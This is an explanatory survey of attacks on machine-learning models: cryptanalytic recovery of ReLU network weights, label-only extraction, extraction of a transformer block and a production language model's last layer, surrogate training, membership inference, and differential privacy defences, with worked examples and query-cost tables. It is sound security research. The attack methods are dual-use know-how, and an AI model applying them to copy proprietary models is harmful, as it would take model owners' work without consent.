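Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which switch off when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is linear and its input gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps, and the jump reveals that unit's weights.

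Take a network with two hidden units:

$$f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2-1)+\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$$

An attacker checks the gradient along a line through the input space and finds that it changes at the input (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 1) on one side and (7, −2) on the other. The difference, (6, −3), is the hidden unit's weights (2, −1) multiplied by its output weight of 3. The attacker can't separate these factors but doesn't need to, because a unit with weights (6, −3) and an output weight of 1 behaves identically. This equivalent unit's weighted inputs and constant must add up to zero at (1, 1), so its constant is −3.

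The attacker can't tell from the jump on which side the unit is active. To find out, the attacker changes the input so that only this unit's total changes. The output stays the same on the side where the unit is inactive.

If a service returns gradients as explanations, the attacker can compute the jump from two queries, regardless of the number of features. Milli and colleagues proved that such explanations are enough to copy a network with one hidden layer. Without them, the attacker has to estimate each gradient by finite differences, which takes more queries as the number of features grows.

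*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this approach to deeper networks using only their outputs. The attacker finds many switching points and, for each one, calculates what the weights would be if the unit that switches there were in the first layer. Units in the first layer give consistent weights wherever they switch, but units in deeper layers don't, so the attacker keeps the weights that appear repeatedly. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

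Deeper layers are harder to copy because the attacker can't set their inputs freely. At any point, about half the units in the previous layer output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several switching points. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which can be enough to ruin the copy of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refined each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

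| Inputs | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 units | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784 | 128 units | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |

The attack on the largest network took less than an hour, and the copy's output was off by at most about 0.00000003. But the attacker knew how many layers and units the network had, could send any numbers as input, and saw unrounded outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. The computation needed to work out which side of each switching point was "on" could also grow exponentially with the number of units.

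### Deeper networks

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) removed that exponential step in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their method's query count and computing time grow only as a fixed power of the network's size. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment behind that result assumed the attacker already knew every unit's weights except for their overall sign. In practice, the 2020 method for finding those weights failed beyond the third layer. Sometimes the switching points didn't provide enough independent equations, and sometimes the attacker mistook a unit in a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack.

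Liu and colleagues fixed both problems and ran the first complete attack with polynomial complexity. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. The copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space, so it wasn't exact everywhere.

### Exact copying from labels alone

A network that returns only labels still reveals some of its structure. The boundary between two labels is flat except for bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker can find these bends and use them to work out the unit's weights.

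*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack of this kind and tested it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but the attack's computing time grew exponentially. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a method that they said took polynomial time.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that hard-label extraction doesn't always take a polynomial number of queries. Some units in trained networks are on for almost every input, and finding an input that switches them off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. The attacker can ignore units that are always off, but not these, because they affect almost every prediction. While such a unit stays on, it is linear, so its effect merges with the next layer's weights. Their attack recovers the combined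 effect from the inputs at which the next layer's units switch on or off.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same team (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) later carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and were trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The attack recovered every unit except those that were almost never on, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs.

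The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer network, nearly all of them to find the bends. These networks have only about 14,000 parameters each, and adding two small layers multiplied the number of queries by 20.

These label-only results also show that rounding has limits as a defence. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that less precise outputs don't generally prevent exact copying, although they can greatly increase the work required. The paper also describes an attack on a defence that trains a network's units to have similar weights, which makes them harder to tell apart.

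### Transformers and language models

The 2020 attack depends on sharp switching points, so it doesn't work on networks with smooth units, which many language models use. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) handles smooth units by measuring how the output curves, which also reveals the directions of the hidden weights.

Another limit was numerical precision. As recently as November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* described exact extraction as limited to small or simple networks that calculate with high precision, usually 64 bits. Many large models use 16 bits, and the rounding can hide the small differences the attacker needs to measure.

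Zheng, Chen and Dong copied larger networks at 16-bit precision in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with several attention units, called heads, followed by a small ordinary network. The attacker sends a sequence of vectors and sees only the block's final output vector. If the last input vector is zero, the heads give every position equal weight, so their combined effect is a simple average that the attacker can measure. The attacker then recovers the ordinary network, separates the heads, and adjusts the whole copy to match the block's outputs more closely.

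The largest block had just over a million parameters and eight heads. At this size, the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. The copy's error was at most 0.11% in one 16-bit format and 0.82% in another, and practically zero at 64 bits.

This is still far from copying a commercial language model. Zheng and colleagues attacked single synthetic blocks whose structure they knew. A language model has many blocks, and its users send and receive text, so they can't choose the vectors that enter a block or see the ones that leave it.

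The last layer of a language model is more exposed because its output is closer to what users see. It converts a hidden vector h into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by multiplying it by a table of weights W. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 entries and h has 1,000 numbers. Each answer then contains 50,000 scores, but all of them depend on only 1,000 hidden numbers:

$$\text{scores}=W h$$

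After 1,000 sufficiently varied answers, every new answer is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker can find the length of the hidden vector by counting the answers needed to reach this point. The answers also determine W, except for an unknown change of coordinates that the earlier layers could cancel out. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of a production language model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's processing. If a service returns only a few of the highest scores, the attacker also needs more queries to collect each full set.

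### Queries per parameter

The table compares the main results. The last column uses Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction for every model, to give a sense of scale.

| Target | What the attacker sees | Size | Queries | Queries per parameter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (average) | Probability | 41 parameters | 41 | 1 | Under 1 cent |
| Logistic regression (average) | Label | 41 parameters | 2,050 | 50 | $0.21 |
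| Softmax regression | 5 probabilities | 530 parameters | 530 | 1 | $0.05 |
| Decision tree | Score, with incomplete queries allowed | 26 leaves | 1,150 | 44 per leaf | $0.12 |
| Random forest | Label and nearest counterfactual | 9,151 nodes | 148 | 0.02 per node | $0.01 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 5 probabilities | 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 5 | $1.11 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | Exact output | 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million | 30 | $300 |
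| Network, 4 hidden layers | Label | About 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion | 390,000 | $530,000 |
| Network, 6 hidden layers | Label | About 14,100 parameters | 106 billion | 7.5 million | $10.6 million |
| Transformer block | 256 numbers | Up to 1.05 million parameters | 200,000 to 500,000 | 0.26 to 0.47 | $20 to $50 |

Copying the transformer block takes fewer queries per parameter than copying a logistic regression only because each answer contains 256 numbers. The attacker collects 67 to 120 numbers per parameter, compared with one for logistic regression and 30 for the network with 100,480 parameters.

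Logistic regression is easy to copy because a simple formula connects its output to its weights. In a ReLU network, the attacker first has to find where each hidden unit switches, and extra layers make those points harder to reach. Attacks on ReLU networks rely on gradients, but gradients don't explain why some models are easier to copy, since a decision tree has no useful gradient and an attacker can still copy it with about a thousand queries.

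Hiding the scores therefore protects a deep network much better than it protects a logistic regression. A label-only attack on a typical logistic regression still costs less than a dollar. At Amazon's speed of about a tenth of a second per prediction, the attack on a six-layer network would take more than 300 years if the attacker sent one query at a time.

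## How well can a model be imitated when it cannot be copied exactly?

An attacker who can't copy a model exactly can usually train another model to give the same answers most of the time. In experiments from 2026 on tabular data, copies of traditional models made with at most 1,000 queries agreed with the originals on about 80% of new records. Copies of one type of image network agreed with the originals on 93% of new images for one dataset and 52% for another. The task, the attacker's choice of queries and the target's overfitting affect how often the two models agree. Networks aren't consistently easier or harder to imitate than traditional models.

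### Training a surrogate

The attacker trains a surrogate model on the target's answers. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Start with a small set of realistic inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the surrogate on the inputs and answers.
4. Create new inputs from the existing ones and return to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

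To imitate the hospital's model, an attacker might start with 100 invented patients. The attacker doesn't need to know who really had a heart attack, because the hospital's model supplies the labels. The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target.

A high rate of agreement, or fidelity, isn't always impressive. If the hospital's model labels 90% of patients low-risk, a surrogate that calls everyone low-risk has a fidelity of 90%. Accurate models also tend to agree without any copying. If two models each classify 95% of patients correctly, they must agree on at least 90%.

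Even near-perfect knowledge of how the target was made doesn't guarantee perfect fidelity. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an existing attack the target network's architecture, initial weights, training images and training settings. The resulting surrogate still disagreed with the target on nearly 6% of test images. They argue that ordinary training teaches the surrogate to perform the task, rather than to imitate the target as the attacker wants. Their own method first uses some queries to estimate the target's weights, then starts the surrogate from those estimates. They report that this improved the fidelity of existing attacks by up to 58.1%.

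A single fidelity figure can also hide where a copy differs from its target. A copy that agrees with the hospital's model on 95% of patients might disagree only on patients over 80. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) questions whether high-fidelity copies behave like their targets, since models with similar accuracy can differ in how fairly they treat groups.

### Using the surrogate's gradients to choose queries

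*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a way to choose new queries using the surrogate's input gradients. The attacker turns each existing input x into a new one:

$$x'=x+\lambda\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

O(x) is the target's label for x, F is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the step size. Suppose the surrogate is the earlier logistic regression with weights of 2 and −1, and the target gave (1, 1) the label 1. The gradient is (0.393, −0.197) and its signs are (+1, −1), so with λ = 0.1 the next query is (1.1, 0.9). The attacker is testing the target in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes.

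Computing this gradient takes no queries, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the target doesn't have to be differentiable.

The number of inputs doubles in each round, so ten rounds starting from 100 images would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 3,600 by adding only 400 inputs per round after the third. They also reversed the direction of the steps every few rounds, which improved fidelity against every target except a decision tree.

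Their experiment is a rare comparison of a network and traditional models under the same attack. All five targets learned from the same 50,000 handwritten digits, and the attacker saw only labels. The table shows fidelity in per cent:

| Surrogate and query budget | Network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, up to 102,400 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
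| Network, 3,600 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 48.6 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression, up to 102,400 | 69.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 34.1 | 71.0 |
| Logistic regression, 3,600 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 41.9 | 70.9 |

The network surrogate imitated the target network and the target logistic regression almost equally well. The logistic regression surrogate was much worse at imitating the network, probably because its straight boundaries can't follow the network's curved ones. A network can therefore seem hard to imitate just because the attacker chose too simple a surrogate.

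SVM surrogates were even more limited. With a query rule designed for SVMs, they matched 80% of the target SVM's answers but only 12% of the neural network's, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

The decision tree may have been hard to imitate because a tree can change its answer when a single pixel crosses a threshold, which is hard for a smooth surrogate to reproduce. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the cause was that the tree isn't differentiable. This seems less likely, because the network surrogate matched up to 86% of the nearest-neighbour model's answers, and that model has no useful gradient either.

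Most published attacks are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) identifies 97 papers on imitating models, 47 of them about image classifiers. Even among those 47, only a small fraction tested attackers with comparable knowledge and access.

### Traditional models with 1,000 queries

Attackers can also choose good queries without gradients. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, attacked five types of traditional model, using a surrogate of the same type as the target each time. Their attack has three stages:

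1. Mix and alter known records to produce a varied set of new ones.
2. Take pairs of records with different predictions and search between them for the point where the prediction changes.
3. Change one feature at a time to just above or below a quartile of that feature in the attacker's own data.

The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast cancer dataset. The table shows fidelity in per cent:

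| Dataset | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | k-nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop choice (17 classes) | 91.6 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| Digits from pen strokes | 86.1 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 49.6 | 73.4 |
| Breast cancer | 78.0 | 88.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 82.5 |
| Adult (census income) | 86.4 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| Nursery school applications | 97.9 | 80.9 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
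| Mushrooms | 80.8 | 79.7 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| Average | 86.8 | 83.2 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 83.2 |

Logistic regression was the easiest to imitate on average, and k-nearest neighbours and decision trees were the hardest. But decision tree results ranged from 49.6% to 89.9%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tree. Some figures are also less impressive than they look. About three-quarters of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a surrogate that always predicted a low income would probably have beaten the tree surrogate's 71.2%.

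The choice of queries can matter more than the type of target. On the crop data, the full attack reached 91.6% fidelity against logistic regression, while a simpler attack with the same query budget reached 38.9%.

Even 91.6% is a poor result here, because the attacker could see exact probabilities. The crop data has seven features, so if the target is a standard softmax regression, eight well-chosen queries would provide enough equations to copy it exactly. Magara and colleagues trained their surrogate only on the labels, not the probabilities.

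They also tested whether explanations of the target's predictions help an attacker choose queries. A ranking of the most important features made no difference on average. Unlike a gradient, it doesn't show which way to change a feature. One popular explanation tool, LIME, also reveals the ranges into which it divides each feature, and using these raised fidelity by up to 41 points. By default, the ranges are quartiles of the service's background data. Attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did about as well, so hiding the ranges would have given the service little protection.

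Counterfactuals reveal more about the model itself. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trained surrogates on inputs paired with their counterfactuals. It reached about 93% fidelity on the census data with 1,000 queries when the attacker knew each feature's distribution.

### Are random forests harder to imitate than linear models?

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a July 2026 preprint, reports that linear models are easier to imitate than random forests. It tested both on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles sorted into four topics (AG News). The attacker saw only labels and made 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 queries, choosing them either at random or adaptively, by picking the inputs about which the surrogate was least certain.

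| Dataset | Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity, 1,000 random | Fidelity, 10,000 random | Fidelity, 1,000 adaptive | Fidelity, 10,000 adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 91.3 | 89.9 | 95.3 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 90.5 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 77.6 | 93.8 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.3 | 92.3 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 35.6 | 44.7 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 72.5 |
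| CIFAR-10 | Linear SVM | 32.5 | 34.4 | 58.3 | 31.0 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random forest | 41.1 | 61.6 | 71.0 | 27.7 | 56.4 |
| AG News | Logistic regression | 88.4 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 51.3 | 95.1 |
| AG News | Linear SVM | 87.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 48.4 | 93.3 |
| AG News | Random forest | 76.8 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 31.7 | 52.3 |

The random forest was the easiest of the three models to imitate on MNIST. It reached a fidelity of 97.38% with random queries, higher than either linear model under any strategy. The preprint's abstract highlights a fidelity of 96.22% for linear models, which is the result for logistic regression on MNIST with 10,000 adaptive queries.

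The evidence that forests are hard to imitate comes mainly from adaptive queries, such as the 52.3% result on news articles. Random queries reached 73.4% against the same forest, and an attacker would use whichever strategy worked better. Adaptive querying also did badly against most targets when limited to 1,000 queries, perhaps because an early surrogate is a poor guide to which inputs would be informative.

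With random queries, fidelity mostly follows the target's accuracy. At each of the three query budgets, the most accurate model on a dataset was also the easiest to imitate, except for a near tie on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries. The forest may have been harder to imitate on news articles because it classified them less accurately, not because forests are inherently harder to copy.

The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage because the queries came from the target's own training inputs. There were at most 15,000 of these inputs, so 10,000 queries covered at least two-thirds of them.

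The preprint averages each result over three random seeds, which is enough to detect large differences, such as the 20-point gap between logistic regression and the forest on news articles. Smaller differences are less certain. On CIFAR-10, the 95% confidence interval for logistic regression with 10,000 random queries is 66.8% to 75.8%, which includes the forest's 71.0%. More seeds would narrow that interval but wouldn't show whether the ranking holds on other datasets. The comparison also includes no neural networks, so it can't show whether they are easier or harder to imitate than these models.

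### Imitating a network without real data

The attacks so far start with realistic inputs, which an attacker may not have. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) began *Data-Free Model Extraction* by measuring how much those inputs matter. Their target network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained on its outputs for similar photographs reached 93.5%. With photographs of house numbers as queries, the best surrogate reached 66.6%, and with handwritten digits, 37.2%. Realistic inputs matter less when the task is easier. Against a network that classified house numbers, even random inputs produced a surrogate with more than 84% accuracy.

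Truong and colleagues then trained a generator to invent the queries. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the target and the surrogate S both classify it. Training adjusts the generator to make their answers differ and the surrogate to make them agree:

$$\min_S\,\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_i\big|t_i(G(z))-s_i(G(z))\big|\Big]$$

Here t_i and s_i are the target's and surrogate's scores for class i before conversion to probabilities. The generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate is still wrong, and the surrogate learns to correct its errors on those images.

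The attacker can train the surrogate using only the target's answers, but training the generator also requires knowing how the disagreement between the surrogate and the target would change if the image changed, which depends on the target's input gradient. The attacker estimates this change with finite differences in a few random directions. The rest of the calculation needs no queries because the attacker has the generator's parameters.

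The attack took 2 million queries to reach 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers, and 20 million to reach 92% of it on CIFAR-10. These percentages compare the two models' accuracy, not how often their predictions agree (fidelity). At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would cost $200 and $2,000.

When a service returns gradients as explanations, the attack in *MEGEX* (2021) uses them to update its generator directly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, these updates are equivalent to those an attacker with white-box access would make.

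Later attacks do not use the target's gradients. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) describes one called IDEAL, which trains its generator using the surrogate's predictions, so it needs far fewer queries. This also helps when a service returns only labels, a setting where *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that Truong and colleagues' approach struggles.

The target's gradients therefore help this kind of attack but are not essential. In principle, an attack like IDEAL could also imitate a decision tree, although researchers developed these methods for image networks.

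### Language models

An attacker can imitate a large language model by sending it prompts and training another model on the responses. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that researchers have reproduced performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with minimal resources, and that later work used optimised prompts to keep the cost low. Similar performance doesn't imply high fidelity, though. Even when both models are right, they may word their answers differently. The copy is also trained only on responses to the kinds of prompts the attacker sends, so one that writes good code might be a poor imitation when asked for medical advice.

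### Networks that are easier to steal reveal less about membership

In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained five types of network on each of four image datasets and attacked all 20 networks. To steal a network, the attacker queried it with images similar to its training data and trained a surrogate with the same architecture on the probabilities the network returned.

The networks that were more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal, with a correlation of −0.82 between the two attacks' success. For example, copies of a ResNet-18 network trained on images of clothing agreed with the original on 92.7% of images. For a ResNet-18 trained on STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, agreement was only 52.4%, but membership inference was much more accurate.

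Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Both networks classified all their training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images was 90.9% for clothing and 52.4% for STL10. An overfitted network picks up quirks from its training images. These quirks help an attacker recognise members, but they are hard to reproduce in a surrogate trained on different images.

The comparison between datasets exaggerates the effect of overfitting, because the attacker also had fewer STL10 images. Liu and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts, so the attacker had about 17,500 images of clothing but 3,250 from STL10.

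A better test is to attack the same networks at different points in training, which keeps the dataset, architecture and number of queries fixed. On two sets of face photographs, membership inference became more accurate between 10 and 100 passes over the data while model stealing became less successful, and both then levelled off.

Having some of the target's own training images didn't help the attacker steal it. Surrogates trained on the target's answers to those images were slightly worse than surrogates trained on its answers to other, similar images. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network is so confident about its training images that its answers reveal little about how it treats other inputs. However, the attacker with the training images also had 30% fewer images.

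Decision trees seem to fit the same pattern, since they leaked the most membership information in Truex and colleagues' experiments and were the hardest models for Papernot and colleagues to imitate. K-nearest neighbours is an exception, because it leaked much less than decision trees but was, on average, the hardest of the five models for Magara and colleagues to imitate.

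## Would a traditional model, or a differently trained one, protect the data better?

On tabular data, replacing a network with logistic regression often reduces what the model reveals about its training records, with little or no loss of accuracy. On images, traditional models are rarely accurate enough to replace a network. Limiting a tree's growth during training removes much of its leakage. Adding noise during training can protect every record, though it sometimes greatly reduces accuracy.

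### Replacing a network on tabular data

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers on the same 10,000 purchase records. The logistic regression classified 69.5% of new records correctly and the network 60.5%. The logistic regression also had a smaller generalisation gap, 25 points against 38. On Pêra and colleagues' nine datasets, logistic regression also did slightly better, matching the networks' accuracy with a smaller gap.

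Boosted trees or an unrestricted decision tree would be a worse choice, since both leaked more than networks in most comparisons. Anyone who can query a logistic regression model can easily copy it. Switching to logistic regression would therefore help a hospital worried about membership inference, but not a bank that wants to keep its scoring formula secret, which would be more exposed.

Some newer networks leak far more than the ones in those comparisons. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on millions of simulated datasets. It takes a hospital's labelled records and a new patient's record as input and makes a prediction without further training. The hospital must therefore keep its records, or something computed from them, available to the model, much as with k-nearest neighbours. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh,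 Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, on 1,014 maternal health records. For the most exposed record, the attack's estimated accuracy was close to 100% on both models.

### Replacing a network on images

Jayaraman and Evans ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100 photographs, after compressing each one to 50 numbers. The network classified 16.8% of new photographs correctly and the logistic regression 15.5%. But the network had memorised its training set perfectly, and an attack with a 5% false-positive rate found 73% of its members, compared with 7% for the logistic regression. (At a 1% false-positive rate the attack found none of the network's members, because the network was just as confident about some of its wrong answers.)

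Logistic regression was much safer here and 1.3 percentage points less accurate, but neither model was accurate enough to be useful. The DenseNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked classified 82% of new CIFAR-100 photographs correctly. A hospital that needs to read X-rays can't give up that much accuracy by switching to logistic regression, so it has to make the neural network leak less.

### Limiting a tree's growth

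Preen and Smith (2026), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, looked for settings that make tree-based models vulnerable to privacy attacks. They trained decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models with many combinations of settings on six datasets, most of them medical, and attacked each model using LiRA with 100 shadow models.

Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. Preen and Smith therefore used one intensive-care dataset to learn simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth of settings, then tested the rules on the other five datasets:

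| Model | Main signs of high risk | Accuracy of the rules on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | More than 7 levels, with leaves of 7 or fewer patients allowed | 91.4% |
| Random forest | More than 3 levels and more than 35 trees | 95.2% |
| XGBoost | More than 3 levels and more than 12 trees, with small leaves allowed | 94.1% |

Labelling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. But the rules correctly identified between 78% and 98% of the high-risk settings on each new dataset.

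Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced performance only slightly. On one dataset, it lowered the best random forest's AUC at its medical task by 0.005 and the highest attack AUC by 0.13. A hospital can apply the rules before training a model.

Preen and Smith also tested three quick checks on finished models, adapted from the rules that statistics offices use before publishing tables:

- The model should have at least ten more training records than adjustable numbers.
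- Each group of patients who get the same prediction should be large enough.
- The model should never give any outcome a probability close to zero.

Depending on the measure, 93% to 99% of the models that failed all three checks showed some leakage, but so did 65% to 80% of the others. Failing the checks is therefore a good reason not to release a model. Preen and Smith compare passing them to the verdict "not proven", because a pass doesn't show that the model is safe.

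The checks are also less informative than they look, because "some leakage" includes scores that could arise by chance. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found significantly more members than guessing would in only 451 of about 73,600 cases. Most of the datasets were small, so real leakage is hard to distinguish from chance.

### How differential privacy works in each model

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Under differential privacy, a training method K must satisfy the following for any set U of possible models:

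$$P(K(D)\in U)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(K(D')\in U)$$

It follows that no membership attack can flag members more than e^ε times as often as non-members. That is 2.7 times when epsilon is 1, but about 3,000 times when epsilon is 8. Jebreel and colleagues' condition for a precise attack requires a ratio of at least 171, which is impossible if epsilon is below about 5.1. (Many methods also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.)

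Differentially private training of a neural network clips each record's parameter gradient to a maximum length C, then adds random noise to the total. Suppose C is 1 and a batch contains two patients, whose gradients are (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. The total is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy total is (0.4, 1.1), and the average used for training is (0.2, 0.55).

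Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (1.65, 1.8), almost entirely because of the first patient. With clipping, removing either patient changes the total by at most 1, so the trainer knows how much noise will hide that change. In a batch of 200, the same noise distorts the average much less because it is divided by 200 instead of 2. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so longer training needs more noise to maintain it.

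**Logistic regression.** Training can use noisy gradients here too, but there are simpler options. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, and one record can move it only a limited distance. The hospital can therefore train normally and add noise to the finished weights, or add a random tilt to the loss before training. If every record has length 1 or less, Jayaraman and Evans give the noise scales as:

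$$\text{loss: }\frac{2}{n\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad \text{finished weights: }\frac{2}{n\lambda\varepsilon}$$

Here n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 patients, an epsilon of 1 and λ = 0.01, the scales are 0.0002 and 0.02. Neither method works on an ordinary neural network, because its loss has many low points and a single record could change which one training reaches.

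*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to make random forests differentially private. The method chooses every split at random, without looking at the data, then adds noise to the number of patients with each outcome in each leaf. Choosing good splits would require looking at the data at every level, which would use up part of the privacy budget each time.

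All the trees use the same patients, so they have to share epsilon. With ten trees and an epsilon of 1, each tree gets 0.1, and the average error in each count is about ten patients. A leaf with six heart-attack patients might have a published count of 0 or 16.

### What the noise costs

Jayaraman and Evans trained models with noisy gradients at many values of epsilon. The table uses the method that needed the least noise. It shows accuracy on new records, calculated from the relative losses they report, and how many of 10,000 members an attack exposed at a 5% false-positive rate:

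| Epsilon | Logistic regression, purchases | Members exposed | Logistic regression, photographs | Members exposed | Network, photographs | Members exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0 | 1.4% | 1 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 23 | 7.6% | 122 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 270 | 14.1% | 329 | 7.9% | 108 |
| 100 | 63.9% | 473 | 15.5% | 456 | 11.4% | 205 |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 566 | 15.5% | 530 | 12.8% | 269 |
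| No noise | 69.5% | 716 | 15.5% | 704 | 16.8% | 7,349 |

Random guessing at a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 members, so the low counts can't come from a single attack on one model. The counts are more useful for comparing settings than for estimating how many people are at risk.

Noise hurt the network more than the logistic regression. At an epsilon of 10, the logistic regression kept 91% of its original accuracy on photographs and the network kept 47%. The network's size is probably one reason. Clipping limits the whole gradient to the same length however many parameters there are, but training adds noise to each parameter's gradient. The network has about 105,000 parameters and the logistic regression 5,100, so the network's total noise is about 4.5 times as large.

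Jayaraman and Evans concluded that settings with little accuracy loss gave little effective privacy, while settings with strong privacy made the models useless. Their tasks were unusually hard, though, with 100 classes and only 100 training records per class. They list earlier work in which two-class models such as logistic regression stayed accurate with an epsilon of 1 or less. The hospital's heart-attack model is closer to these two-class models.

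Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared private models on 33 tabular datasets. They used noisy gradients to train a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, and introduced PrivTab, a private tabular foundation model. PrivTab condenses the hospital's records into a summary, limits each record's contribution to it, and adds noise. Every later prediction uses only the noisy summary, so further queries reveal nothing more about the records.

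PrivTab was more accurate than private logistic regression and the private network when privacy was moderate or strong, and the network matched it only when privacy was weak. PrivTab's lead over the network was largest on small datasets, while its lead over logistic regression generally grew with the size of the dataset. This suggests that private logistic regression works better on small datasets and private networks on large ones. PrivTab took about ten milliseconds to fit a dataset, while the other two took minutes.

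Models usually need each feature rescaled using its average and spread, and these statistics also reveal something about the patients. The main comparison did not account for this. In a separate test on five datasets, Alrawajfeh and colleagues added noise to the statistics, and PrivTab still ranked first overall.

For images, private training looks like a better option than switching to a traditional model. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 60% with an epsilon of about 1 and just over 80% with an epsilon of about 8, compared with more than 99% for the best models trained without privacy. In the July 2026 preprint on classical models, an ordinary random forest reached only 41% on CIFAR-10 and a logistic regression 36%, although they had fewer training images.

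### Reconstructing records from private forests

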